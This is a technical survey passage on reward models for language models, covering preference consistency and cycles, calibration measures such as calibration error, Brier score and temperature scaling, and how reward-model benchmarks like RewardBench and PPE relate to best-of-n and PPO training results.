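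Researchers have also treated language models as judges with preferences of their own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a score for each event, called its utility, using the formula that gives each event a mean and a spread rather than Bradley-Terry.

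Larger models had more consistent preferences. For the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, the researchers calculate from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

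The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence than it looks, because decisive judges produce fewer cycles whether or not a single score fits them better. If a judge follows Bradley-Terry exactly and compares three evenly spaced items, a single round of comparisons produces a cycle 13% of the time when neighbors are separated by a score gap of 1, and 0.4% of the time when the gap is 3. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models were also more decisive, which could account for much of the fall in cycles. Some of the smaller models' indecision may come from pooling answers across both orders of the options, since a model that always picks the first option then looks indifferent between everything.

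The held-out test is better evidence of a consistent order, but it measured only whether the fitted utilities predicted the preferred event, not whether the predicted probabilities were accurate. The formula also gives each event its own spread, so it can fit choices that Bradley-Terry can't. These results support a single ranking of the events more than they support Bradley-Terry scores.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) questions whether fitting utilities to a fixed list of events is the right test. Any consistent order passes, so a model could rank saving five people above saving ten and still pass if its preferences contained no cycles. The researchers therefore had a language model write "value ladders", each with an original statement, three versions that were worse in some respect and three that were better. If a model's values are coherent, the utilities it assigns should rise from the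 worse versions to the better ones.

Across 100 ladders, language models were less coherent than earlier work had suggested, and reasoning seemed to matter more than size. The earlier work could also be right, since preferences can be transitive without responding sensibly to changes in the options. Some of the apparent incoherence might come from the ladders, if the language model that wrote them made changes that aren't clear improvements. But the criticism seems fair, and it applies to reward models too, since a model can fit the comparisons we have and still give new responses scores that don't make sense.

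### Several scores per response

If judges disagree because they care about different things, one remedy is to score each response on several qualities and let each user weight them. Asking people to rate every quality separately is expensive. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) extract the scores from ordinary comparisons instead.

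A reward model's final layer computes a score as a weighted sum of the numbers that describe a response. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, Luo and colleagues subtracted the rejected response's numbers from the chosen one's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to these differences. Each direction is a set of weights, so each gives a separate score. For a new user, the method tests the directions on a few of that user's own comparisons and gives more weight to those that predict them well.

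They tested the first 100 directions on RewardBench and on a set of comparisons that ask for particular qualities.

| Test | One trained score, 2 billion parameters | Best of 100 directions | One trained score, 8 billion parameters | Best of 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench overall | 73.3% | 73.5% | 86.2% | 86.9% |
| Particular qualities, overall | 71.4% | 73.5% | 85.3% | 83.9% |
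| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 71.9% | 89.9% |
| Humor | 69.0% | 96.4% | 89.3% | 95.2% |
| Scientific rigor | 88.1% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 96.4% |

The best direction for a particular quality was often much better than a single trained score, but no direction did much better overall. The gains are somewhat inflated because the best direction for each quality was chosen using the same test that measured its accuracy. Some of these tests have little more than 80 comparisons, and the best of 100 random guessers would typically get about 64% on a test of that size. This effect can't explain the 96% for humor, but it could explain some of the smaller gains.

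Someone has to supply the weights for a weighted sum. Luo and colleagues need comparisons from each user, and a chatbot that serves everyone in the same way still needs a single set of weights. Weighted sums can help when judges disagree with each other, but they can't represent a cycle, in which one judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the sum is a single score once that judge's weights are fixed.

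### Models that allow cycles

To represent a cycle, a model has to compare the responses directly. It could read both and predict the winner, but ranking 500 responses would then take 124,750 readings, one for each pair. General preference models with vector embeddings avoid this by giving each response a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, x_i and y_i, and the log-odds of i over j are

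x_i y_j − y_i x_j

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If every y is 1, the formula reduces to x_i − x_j, which is Bradley-Terry. The formula can also produce a cycle. For example, A, B and C could be arrows of length 1 from a common center, 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are then all 0.87, which is a probability of 70%. Giving each response more numbers allows more complicated patterns, and no response ever needs more numbers than there are responses.

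A model that gives each response a pair of numbers instead of a single score needs data that can determine the extra number. If no response appears in more than one comparison, a single score can fit the data as well as a pair can, and any cycles the model predicts will depend on how the network generalizes. The model may also fit noise in the data and predict cycles that don't exist.

If a preference model allows cycles, there may be no best response for a policy to aim for. Xing points to Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues published in 2024. It treats the problem as a game in which two policies each write a response and the preference model picks the winner. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. For the cycle with three preferences of 70%, that policy writes each response a third of the time. Against a rival that always writes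 A, it ties when it writes A, wins 30% of the time when it writes B and wins 70% when it writes C. Counting a tie as half a win, its average is 50%.

An uneven cycle can give surprising results. Suppose judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 70%. If each pair is compared equally often, A has the most wins and Bradley-Terry ranks it first. The unbeatable policy writes A only one time in seven, B two times in seven and C four times in seven. If it wrote A more often, a rival could beat it by always writing C. A's large margin over B helps little, because it matters only when the rival writes B. It isn't obvious that users would be better off with this mixture than with A every time.

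The game's unbeatable policy can also give a large minority its last choice. When 55% of judges rank the responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, the policy always writes A. In the Pell Grant example, it would never mention the grant. Nash learning also doesn't recover differences that judges overlook. Xing notes that it can learn cyclic preferences accurately without showing which response people would prefer after paying full attention.

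### The case for keeping one score

The best argument for a single score is that the measured misfit is small. Two percentage points is much less than the disagreement between individual judges, and a more flexible model could easily lose that much by fitting noise. This argument is fairly strong for leaderboards, where the Arena votes provide direct evidence. It is weaker for individual responses, where most data sets can't be used to detect a misfit.

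A single score is also much easier to use. Developers can pick the highest-scoring of many responses, average the scores over prompts, or subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With cyclic preferences, even picking the best of three responses may require a random draw. Some cycles are probably mistakes that people would correct if they noticed them, and a policy shouldn't learn to reproduce those. A single score removes the cycle, though the resulting order may not be the one people would settle on after more thought.

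Judges have different needs, and they miss some differences between responses. These problems are more serious than cycles, and a model that allows cycles solves neither. When judges' needs differ, it helps to record who made each comparison and which instructions they followed, so that developers can fit separate scores and decide openly how to combine them. When judges miss differences, they need more time or better tools.

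Developers could test for a cycle among three responses to a prompt with 30 judgments, ten on each pair. If the true preferences formed a cycle, with each response preferred to the next 70% of the time, the sum of the log-odds around the loop would typically be just over two standard errors from zero. Developers could repeat this for a few hundred prompts to find out whether such cycles are common enough to matter.

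## Are the probabilities and score gaps calibrated?

Even when one score per response fits the judges' preferences, a reward model's scores may be too far apart or too close together. How much this matters depends on what developers do with the scores.

Picking the best of n responses to a prompt uses only their order, so any error that preserves the order is harmless. Training a policy also uses the sizes of the gaps, but the rewards affect the best policy only through the ratio r/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so trying several values of β and keeping the best one also corrects for scores that are too large or too small by a constant factor.

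Changing β can't correct uneven errors because it rescales every gap by the same factor. If a reward model makes the gap between bread responses A and B twice as large as it should be but gets the gap between B and C right, doubling β corrects the first gap and halves the second.

Gap sizes also matter when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system choosing between a risky action, which is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one with mediocre results. Suppose the good outcome is worth 1 unit more than the mediocre one, and the catastrophe 20 units less. The risk is worth taking only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 21. If the catastrophe is worth only 5 units less, the limit rises to 1 in 6, although the order of the three outcomes hasn't changed.

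### Measuring calibration

Suppose we test a reward model on 300 pairs that it didn't see in training. To keep the example small, we assume the model gives only three sizes of score gap.

| Score gap | Predicted wins for the higher-scored response | Observed wins | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62 of 100 | 11 points |
| 2 | 88% | 73 of 100 | 15 points |
| 4 | 98% | 88 of 100 | 10 points |

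A reliability diagram plots predicted rates on the horizontal axis and observed rates on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. These three lie below it, so the model is overconfident.

The expected calibration error averages the errors, weighting each group by its share of the pairs. Here it is 12 percentage points, or 0.12. Real predictions take many values, so researchers first sort them into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed rate.

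This measure has some weaknesses. With 100 pairs in a bin, a perfectly calibrated model will typically be off by two to four percentage points by chance. Opposite errors in the same bin also cancel. For example, a model might predict a 70% chance that the favored response wins for every pair in a bin. If that response wins 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 50% of the time in the other half, the bin looks perfectly calibrated. A model that gives every response the same score can also have no calibration error, because it predicts 50% for every pair and each response in a pair wins half the time on average.

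Two other measures, the Brier score and log loss, penalize that useless model because they score each prediction separately. Lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. It is the quantity that Bradley-Terry training minimizes, but measured on new pairs.

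| Predictions for the 300 pairs | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| The reward model's | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| The observed rates | 0 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

The last row isn't zero because even someone who knew the exact probabilities couldn't predict every noisy choice. The reward model orders 74% of the pairs correctly, but its log loss is closer to that of a model that always predicts 50% than to the best possible value. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. If the model gets a pair wrong by a score gap of 10, that pair adds 10 to the total log loss but only about 1 to the total of squared errors.

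### Why each pair counts twice

The first table grouped pairs by the higher-scored response. Many calibration tests instead use the probability that the first response in a pair beats the second, so the order matters. Preference data sets usually list the chosen response first, in which case the first response always wins.

Always putting the chosen response first can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose every pair has a score gap of 1, and the higher-scored response wins 73% of the time, as the model predicts. The model then gives the chosen response a 73% chance of winning in 73% of the pairs and a 27% chance in the rest. Because the first response is always the chosen one, its observed win rate is 100% in both groups, so the calibration error is 39 percentage points.

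*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting every pair in both orders. A prediction that A has a 73% chance of beating B also counts as a prediction that B has a 27% chance of beating A, with the recorded outcome reversed. This makes the reliability diagram symmetric about its center, and an overconfident model's line is flatter than the diagonal.

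The reversed copies contain no new information, so we calculate the margin of error from the 300 original pairs, not from 600. The bins also need an edge at 50%. If one bin runs from 40% to 60%, both copies of a pair fall into it whenever the prediction is in that range. The average prediction and the observed rate in that bin are then both exactly 50%, whatever the judges chose.

### Repairing overconfidence with a temperature

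The simplest repair for an overconfident model is to divide every score gap by the same number, called a temperature:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)/T))

We choose the value of T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pairs, which should be separate from the pairs used for the final test. In the example, T is about 2. The three gaps become 0.5, 1 and 2, and the predictions become 62%, 73% and 88%, which match the observed rates. The order within each pair stays the same, so accuracy is still 74%.

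Estimating a single number doesn't take much data, but 300 pairs still leave T fairly uncertain. The range within two standard errors of the estimate is about 1.6 to 2.6.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) puts a similar factor into the Bradley-Terry formula itself to describe how noisy the judge is. Noise in the judgments sets the unit of the scale, as it did for Thurstone, so using a temperature of 2 is equivalent to treating the judges as twice as noisy as the model assumed.

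A temperature can make a wrong ranking less confident, but it can't reverse it. It also can't fix errors that differ between kinds of prompt. Suppose that, at a gap of 2, the higher-scored response wins 95% of mathematics pairs and 73% of style pairs. With equal numbers of each, a temperature of 1.2 brings the prediction to the overall rate of 84%. The overall calibration error is then zero, but the prediction is still wrong by 11 points for each kind of pair. Fitting a separate temperature for each kind of prompt would solve this, if we know which kinds to separate.

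Even within one kind of prompt, a single temperature may not correct all the errors. If judges answer at random 10% of the time, the higher-scored response wins 71% of the time at a gap of 1 and 93% at a gap of 4. Matching the first rate takes a temperature of 1.1, and matching the second takes 1.5. A temperature also can't correct for a persistent cycle. If the fit has given three responses the same score, dividing by the temperature leaves every gap at zero.

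In policy training, changing the temperature has the same effect as changing β, so a temperature adds nothing if developers have already tuned β. It is more useful when people or programs read the probabilities directly. But a temperature that was right at the start of training may become wrong as the policy's responses change.

### Preferred or correct?

Whether a probability is calibrated depends on what it is the probability of. In some papers on reward models, it is the share of judges who prefer a response, while in others it is the chance that the response is correct. These can be very different. For example, responses A and B about bread are both correct, but a judge prefers B to A only a third of the time.

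*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that a Bradley-Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct. A developer who wants to block unsafe responses or pass hard questions to a stronger model must first convert the scores into the relevant probability. That would require data on which responses were safe or correct.

Measuring calibration against the wrong target can make a well-calibrated reward model look miscalibrated. Suppose a benchmark contains pairs in which one response is certainly correct, and 75% of judges prefer it. A model that predicts 75% for every such pair matches the judges perfectly but looks underconfident by 25 percentage points when tested against the correct answers.

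The tests in *RewardUQ* are closer to measuring correctness, because RewardBench designates one response in each pair as better, rather than recording a split of votes. *RewardUQ* tests four methods of estimating uncertainty, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three training data sets. The calibration error was usually below 0.10. No method was consistently the best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method.

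These errors are fairly low, but the researchers had ruled out any training settings that gave a calibration error above 0.05 on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. Reward models chosen only for accuracy might be less well calibrated. Of the two models with detailed results, the smaller one made most of its predictions close to 50% and was slightly overconfident when it did favor one response.

*RewardUQ* also tests upper and lower bounds on the probabilities, and the bounds' error was usually below 0.04. This test is easier because the bounds count as wrong only if the observed rate falls outside them, so bounds of 0% and 100% would get a perfect result.

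*Calibrated Preference Learning* tested the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each prompt, the researchers turned a model's four scores into probabilities of being the best response, using the Plackett-Luce model. They pooled the probabilities for all four responses, sorted them into ten bins, and compared them with how often those responses were the correct ones. (Their printed formula leaves out the exponentials, but this is probably a slip, since raw scores can be negative.)

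Better-calibrated models tended to have higher accuracy on the benchmark. The relationship was strong overall. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

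Part of the relationship between accuracy and calibration may be automatic. If two models are both 90% confident on average, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 70%, the more accurate one will also be better calibrated. Each model's scores also have their own scale, and fitting a temperature to each model could change the calibration ranking without changing any model's accuracy. The comparison would be worth repeating with fitted temperatures.

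Pooling all four responses also makes the errors look smaller. Suppose a model gives its top-ranked response a 97% chance and the other three 1% each, but the top response is correct only 80% of the time. The top response's probability is off by 17 points, but the pooled error is only 8.5 points, because three quarters of the predictions are small numbers that can't be much too high.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a much larger improvement, with a calibration error of 5.2% against 26.7% for its baseline. The new model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Its training also used labels that marked responses as bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) or good (7 to 9). Without those labels, the error was 10.6%.

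This result doesn't show that Bradley-Terry models are worse calibrated, because the baseline, listed only as Qwen-2.5-32B, seems to be the language model before any reward training. The test also measures whether the model puts single responses in the right one of the three quality levels, not the probability that one response beats another. The researchers also trained the same network with the Bradley-Terry loss, which lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on their benchmarks, but they give no calibration error for that version. The results do suggest that collecting some absolute labels helps if developers want scores with an absolute meaning.

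### Matching the split among judges

If the target is the share of annotators who prefer a response, the test data should include several judgments of each pair. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, used four data sets of this kind to train ensembles, groups of reward models that cast weighted votes. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, models with 70% of the total weight should prefer it. The first model learns from the annotators' split on each pair, and each later model learns from the errors left by the earlier ones.

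An ensemble doesn't need one member for every annotator. If we copied the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share of annotators who prefer a given response in the pair. This is never more than 1/(4k), so 25 members keep the expected squared error at or below 0.01. Ensembles can also represent disagreements that a single score can't, such as the cycle that comes from mixing the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB.

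In the experiments, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single reward model could achieve if it always gave its preferred response 100% of the vote. Using more than about six models made little further difference.

But a Bradley-Terry model doesn't have to assign 100% probability to the response it scores higher. When 70% of annotators prefer A, the all-or-nothing model has a squared error of 0.09, while a Bradley-Terry model that predicts 70% has none. So the experiments don't show that an ensemble is better calibrated than one Bradley-Terry model with a well-chosen temperature. The better argument for ensembles is that each member can be used to train a separate policy, which preserves minority preferences after training.

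The number of annotators also limits how well we can measure calibration. The MultiPref data set has about four annotators per pair, and the majority choice gets 63% of the votes on average. If the true share is 63%, the observed share of four votes is typically off by 24 percentage points, so even perfect predictions would have a squared error of 0.058. This noise affects all models about equally, so it matters less for comparing models than for judging how good each one is.

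### Are the relative gaps right?

Calibration error doesn't distinguish between scores with the wrong overall scale and scores with the wrong relative gaps. Only the scale is easy to fix. To measure errors in the relative gaps separately, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation. This is the correlation, across many pairs, between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps, regardless of which response is ahead.

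For the bread responses, the true gaps are 0.69 for A and B, 0.69 for B and C, and 1.39 for A and C. A model that triples every score has a correlation of 1, although its probabilities are far too extreme. A model that gives scores of 1.39, 1.20 and 0 has the right order and total range, but it puts B much too close to A, so its correlation is only 0.62. A model that reverses the order but keeps the gaps the same size also gets 1, so researchers need to report accuracy alongside this measure. Calculating the correlation exactly also requires the true scores, which are known only in simulations.

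Ordinary comparisons give only indirect information about the relative sizes of score gaps. ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, adds information from response times, on the theory that people answer faster when they have a stronger preference. Because some people answer everything faster than others, the method ranks each annotator's comparisons separately from fastest to slowest and uses only the order.

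It then fits a Plackett-Luce ranking in which each comparison is an item whose score is the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. A dummy item with a score of zero always comes last, which pushes the gaps to be positive. For two comparisons with gaps g_1 and g_2, the first of them faster, the probability of the ranking is

exp(g_1) / (exp(g_1) + exp(g_2) + 1) × exp(g_2) / (exp(g_2) + 1)

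With one comparison, only the second factor remains, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

In simulations with three kinds of artificial choices and response times, ResponseRank matched the results of the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with 61% to 83% as much data. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the response times, so it came from the information in those times. But the simulations assumed a link between strong preferences and fast answers. With real essays, differences in length and difficulty would weaken that link. Grouping comparisons by length and difficulty might reduce the problem, but would leave fewer comparisons in each group.

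### Scores from different prompts

Everything so far has compared responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, the best policy, the accuracy or the calibration error. It also doesn't change the difference between two policies' average rewards on the same prompts.

The constants cause problems when developers compare a score with a fixed threshold, or keep the highest-scoring answers across a large set of prompts. A threshold of zero might reject good answers about tax law and accept bad ones about bread.

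Constant offsets in the scores also affect estimates of uncertainty. Researchers commonly train several reward models and use the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty. Suppose one model gives A and B scores of 1.39 and 0.69, and another gives 11.39 and 10.69. Both models predict the same probability that A is preferred to B, but their scores for A have a standard deviation of about 7. *RewardUQ* adds a training term that keeps scores centered near zero, and calls this a crucial step that researchers often overlook.

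In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the sizes of reward gaps to compare 18 language models. They subtract the average reward from every score and divide by the standard deviation, both calculated over all prompts together. They then apply the logistic formula to the gap between the scores of two models' responses, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one.

Subtracting the average score leaves each gap unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation rescales it, and that standard deviation includes differences between prompts that the training comparisons may never have determined. For example, suppose the scores within each prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the constants added to each prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 2. The overall standard deviation is then 2.2, so a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.45 and a 73% preference becomes 61%. Li and colleagues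 report calibration errors of only 0.01 to 0.03 on these comparisons, but they measured agreement with probabilities they had built from the rewards, not with human votes.

Their method also uses benchmarks with known answers, which give the language models a common standard. On everyday questions, which had no such benchmarks, the rankings produced with their own reward model and with a public one had a rank correlation of only 0.25. In the three subjects with benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.84 and 0.99. Both versions used the same benchmark answers there, so they would agree to some extent even if the reward scores were useless.

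To put scores for different prompts on one scale, we need a question that means the same thing for every prompt. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) does this for search results. A language model compares the documents found for each query, and the researchers fit Bradley-Terry scores to its preferences. The model then answers the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, such as whether the document is on the right topic and whether it answers the query directly.

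They combine the two using item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts students on one scale by their answers to shared questions. Here the documents take the test. The probability that document i passes criterion c for query j is

σ( γ_c × (τ_j θ_i + α_j − b_c) )

where θ_i is the document's Bradley-Terry score, b_c is the difficulty of the criterion, and γ_c sets how sharply the criterion separates good documents from bad ones. The offset α_j supplies the constant that the comparisons left open. The scale τ_j, which is always positive, allows for a judge that is more decisive on some queries than on others. The criteria are the same for every query, so they tie all the scores together.

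For example, a direct answer has a fitted difficulty of 0.71 and a sharpness of 1.16. Suppose two documents, found for different queries, both have a Bradley-Terry score of 1. If the first query has a scale of 1 and an offset of −1, its document scores 0 on the common scale and has a 30% chance of answering directly. If the second query has a scale of 2 and no offset, its document scores 2 and has an 82% chance.

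The fitted scales varied about threefold between queries, so adjusting the offsets alone wouldn't have been enough. To test the result, 46 people graded 2,268 documents without seeing the scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 with the raw Bradley-Terry scores to 0.795 after calibration. Calibration didn't change the order of documents within each query, so all of the improvement came from better comparisons between queries.

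The calibrated scores also gave fairly accurate probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.054 when predicting whether a person would grade a document as useful. When predicting the language model's own yes-or-no answers, calibration reduced the error from 0.371 to 0.017. However, 0.371 is a weak baseline, because a raw Bradley-Terry score is not meant to predict whether a document would pass a criterion.

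The human graders answered questions that resembled the five criteria, which probably helped the method. The questions and criteria both measured how relevant a document seemed, not whether it was true. Schmidt and colleagues suggest using the same approach for chatbot comparisons and for rewards in training, but they tested it only on search. For chatbots, the hard part would be finding questions that work equally well for a tax problem and a poem, since "Is it accurate?" suits the tax problem much better.

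## Testing reward models, 2020 to 2026

Most tests of reward models check only whether they rank responses correctly, usually by measuring pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons. This accuracy is easy to calculate, but it depends on the quality of the labels as well as the reward model.

### The ceiling from noisy labels

Suppose a reward model picks the better response in 90% of pairs, but 25% of the labels are wrong at random. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

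0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%

If a model's true accuracy is a and the share of wrong labels is e, its measured accuracy is e + a(1 − 2e). With 25% of labels wrong, a perfect model would score 75%, and a model that is right 80% of the time would score 65%. Wrong labels therefore lower models' scores and shrink the differences between them.

We can estimate the labelers' error rate, e, from how often they agree. If each errs independently with probability e, two of them agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Labelers comparing news summaries for Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 agreed 66.9% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 21% and a ceiling of 79% on a reward model's measured accuracy. Their reward model matched 66.5% of the choices, so it may have been right about 78% of the time. These estimates assume equal noise on every pair, and the ceiling is lower if the errors are mostly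 on close pairs.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. The best reward model matched 66.6% of the votes, and a panel of AI judges matched 68.6%. Only one person voted on each pair, so we can't calculate how often people agree with each other, but the highest achievable accuracy must be at least about 68.6%.

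Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. If 25% of labels are wrong because labelers prefer longer responses, and the reward model has learned exactly the same preference, it would score 100% against those labels while being right only 75% of the time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar point about testing the trained policy. If human approval is used both to train the policy and to test it, failures in training and testing will tend to coincide.

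### How the benchmarks build their pairs

One way to avoid both problems is to use pairs with a known right answer. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, many of them from existing test sets. Some pair a working program with a buggy one. Others test whether the model scores a refusal higher than an answer when a request is harmful, and lower when it isn't.

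Frick and colleagues objected that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes language models make on their own. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One uses 16,038 Arena votes by 6,120 people. For the other, they took 2,555 questions from five automatically marked benchmarks, including mathematics problems and programming tasks, and sampled 32 answers to each from the same language model. They removed most questions where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. The reward model has to tell right answers from wrong ones.

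*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones. The method of identifying the correct response depended on the subject. Two AI judges had to agree on factual accuracy, a program checked whether responses followed instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and people checked every mathematics item by hand.

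Two other benchmarks from 2024 are RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle errors and style, and RMB, which measures agreement with human or AI preferences and includes sets of more than two responses. Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on most of these benchmarks, which lets us compare the benchmarks' difficulty.

| Benchmark | Basis for the right answer | Score from guessing | Best of the 17 models |
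|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly existing test sets | 50% | 89% |
| RM-Bench | Correctness | 50% | 71% |
| PPE, human votes | One person's vote | 50% | 64% |
| PPE, correctness | Automatic marking | 50% | 65% |
| RewardBench 2 | Correctness | 25% on most prompts | 73% |

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Much of the drop could come from the format, which requires a model to rank the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that gets each of these comparisons right 90% of the time would get all three right only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

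RewardBench 2 also includes 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If a model gives red 3, green 1 and brown 0.5, it ranks the answers correctly but fails this test, because red and green are 2 points apart while green is only 0.5 above brown. Few benchmarks test the sizes of score gaps, and this test doesn't depend on the model's overall scale.

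The highest score in Malik and colleagues' table is 84.1%, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 98% on spotting off-topic answers but only 66% on precise instructions. Newer benchmarks test narrower skills. *PRMB* (2026), for example, covers counseling conversations. Its researchers checked it by having each reward model pick the best of 16 responses, but they judged the picks with BERTScore, a measure of text similarity that they admit is superficial.

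### Tau between two orderings of responses

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Researchers use it in two different tests of reward models. One compares a model's ranking of responses with a trusted ranking. The other compares a benchmark's ranking of reward models with the quality of the policies trained on them.

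*IF-RewardBench* (2026) is an example of the former. It tests how well 22 judge models, including reward models, rank several responses by whether they follow instructions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, had an average tau of only 0.133, which would be a pairwise accuracy of 57% if there were no ties. Its tau was 0.205 for conversations with several turns but 0.039 for instructions in the system prompt, which a developer writes to govern a whole conversation. InternLM2-20B-Reward averaged 0.040, barely better than chance. Ranking every response is harder than finding the one that obeys a rule, since some responses may be almost equally good. Even so, a high average on a general benchmark doesn't guarantee a good ordering on a particular task.

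Ties can also lower tau a great deal. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, compared scores from a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, with scores from GPT-5 on 480 responses. Tau was 0.36, but the small model gave 61% of the responses a score of exactly 0.85. Among pairs it scored differently, it agreed with GPT-5 on 73.6%, which corresponds to a tau of 0.47 for those pairs alone.

Sood also reports 84.6% accuracy when comparing responses to the same prompt, but this comes from just 26 comparisons. In 18 of them, one response came from a deliberately unhelpful chatbot, and the judge got all 18 right. It got four of the other eight right, which is no better than chance.

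Frick and colleagues averaged each reward model's outputs to rank 20 chatbots, then calculated tau between that ranking and the human one. Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model on the human votes, had a tau of 0.82 even though it matched only 66.6% of individual votes. Averaging over hundreds of responses removes most of the noise, but during training the reward model has to pick the better of a policy's own responses to a single prompt. This may explain why the chatbot-level tau had almost no correlation with how good the trained policies were.

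### Tau between benchmarks and trained policies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether accuracy predicts training results. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies. For each proxy, they measured how much of the possible improvement in true reward a policy achieved by optimizing that proxy.

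Tau between accuracy and this result was 0.66 when the policy picked the best of n responses, and 0.47 when Wen and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both figures are imprecise, because tau between two unrelated rankings of ten models has a standard deviation of 0.25. They had 90 pairings of a true reward with a copy, but these reuse the same ten models. The models also differed only in the amount of random noise in their training labels. Real reward models differ in their biases too, which probably makes accuracy less informative.

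The choice of responses also affected how well a test predicted results. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n contained a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, the best pairs contained a very good response and a middling one, perhaps because PPO improves the policy more. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two improved prediction slightly.

Malik and colleagues tested reward models that people might use in practice. They had 113 of them pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. They then used 17 reward models for PPO training, starting each run from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. We can calculate tau from their published scores.

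| Reward models | Number | Tau with best-of-16 results | Tau with PPO results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy, good scores | 9 | 0.49 | −0.26 |
| Same model family and prompts, poor scores | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different model family or prompts | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| All | 17 | 0.66 | −0.12 |

The benchmark predicted best-of-16 results fairly well but did not predict PPO results overall. The nine good models in the top row scored between 50% and 69% on RewardBench 2, yet their policies all ended within 1.2 points of each other, so their order is probably mostly noise. These nine raised the starting policy's average on the test tasks from 54.1 to about 60. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 73%, came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than the Tulu family, and raised the average only to 54.5. The tau of −1 is striking, but it is based on only five models,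 three from a different family than the policy and two trained on different prompts.

A very low reward model score was a useful warning of a weak policy. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained three of the models on reversed preferences. These models scored 41%, 22% and 6%, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

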